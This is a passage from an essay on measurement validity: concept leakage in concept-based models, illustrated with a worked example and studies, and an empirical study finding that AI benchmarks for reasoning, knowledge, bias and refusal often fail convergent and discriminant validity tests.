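leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Suppose two concepts are each present in half of all images, independently, and the task is to say whether at least one is present. Knowing whether the first concept is present provides 38% of the information about the answer. Now suppose the model's score for the first concept is 0.9 when that concept is present, 0.4 when only the second is present, and 0.1 when neither is. With a threshold of 0.5, the score detects the first concept perfectly. But the score also determines the answer, so its leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

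A final classifier that uses only this score is always right. If someone replaces the score with the true value of the first concept, 0 or 1, the classifier can no longer recognise images with only the second concept and gets a quarter of all images wrong.

Parisini and colleagues found the same problem in trained models with nearly identical accuracy. On images of simple 3D shapes, two models predicted both the concepts and the final label perfectly. The researchers then gave the true concepts to each model's final classifier and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on true concepts. One model's classifier did just as well, and the other's was 67 percentage points less accurate. In two other pairs, the leakier model fell short by 14 and 30 points.

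Across eight tests on synthetic and real data, the leakage measure correlated with this shortfall at 0.49 to 0.84. A second measure, of the extra information that the concept scores carry about each other, correlated with it at 0.41 to 0.86.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because the labelled concepts rarely include everything a task requires. If nobody labelled scales, for example, a model limited to the labelled concepts may be bad at recognising reptiles. On this account, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The model must keep the useful information that the labelled concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in a known part of the representation, where a user can correct it separately.

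Espinosa Zarlenga trained a bird classifier with 22 labelled concepts and 500 extra unlabelled units to make good predictions even when all the concepts had their true values. The classifier identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage, and the two models detected the concepts about equally well (AUROC 0.937 and 0.939). They also relied on similar concepts. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted units for a species, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the model without leakage.

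This is a good argument for letting a model use information beyond the named concepts, but not for letting a named concept's score depend on that information. In the bird classifier, the extra information had 500 units of its own. The second condition for benign leakage resembles discriminant validity, and Espinosa Zarlenga compares it to the aim of finding SAE latents that each respond to one concept. Activations can contain any amount of information about food without harming a service score, as long as the score doesn't depend on it.

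### Testing the benchmarks

The same reasoning applies to AI benchmarks, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of questionnaires. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

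Safety benchmarks often lacked convergent evidence. For example, correlations between bias benchmarks were frequently near or below zero. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other but lacked discriminant evidence, because a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often ranked models as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. Refusal and over-refusal were easier to separate, because models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones.

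Method variance was also substantial. Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models. Sharing a score format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, had a coefficient of 0.275, while sharing a concept had a coefficient of 0.138. When they only distinguished grading by a language model from all other formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted greater similarity. Similarly, gender and race scores from one bias benchmark agreed more than gender scores from two different benchmarks.

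The accuracy score of BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, is a clear example of a score that may not measure what its label says, in this case bias. It correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and both errors lower the accuracy score equally.

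The correlations alone can't show that a benchmark is invalid. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which could make different capability benchmarks agree. Bias may also be several different things, so two valid bias benchmarks could disagree.

Interpretability scores can share methods in the same way, although none of the 56 benchmarks measures interpretability. The weak agreement that Wang and colleagues found between auto-interpretability and steering scores could come partly from method variance, because language models judge both. Researchers could check this by ranking a set of SAEs on description quality and on steering, each judged once by a language model and once by people. If the language model's two rankings agree with each other more than its steering ranking agrees with the human steering ranking, the choice of judge affects the scores more than the property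 they are meant to measure.
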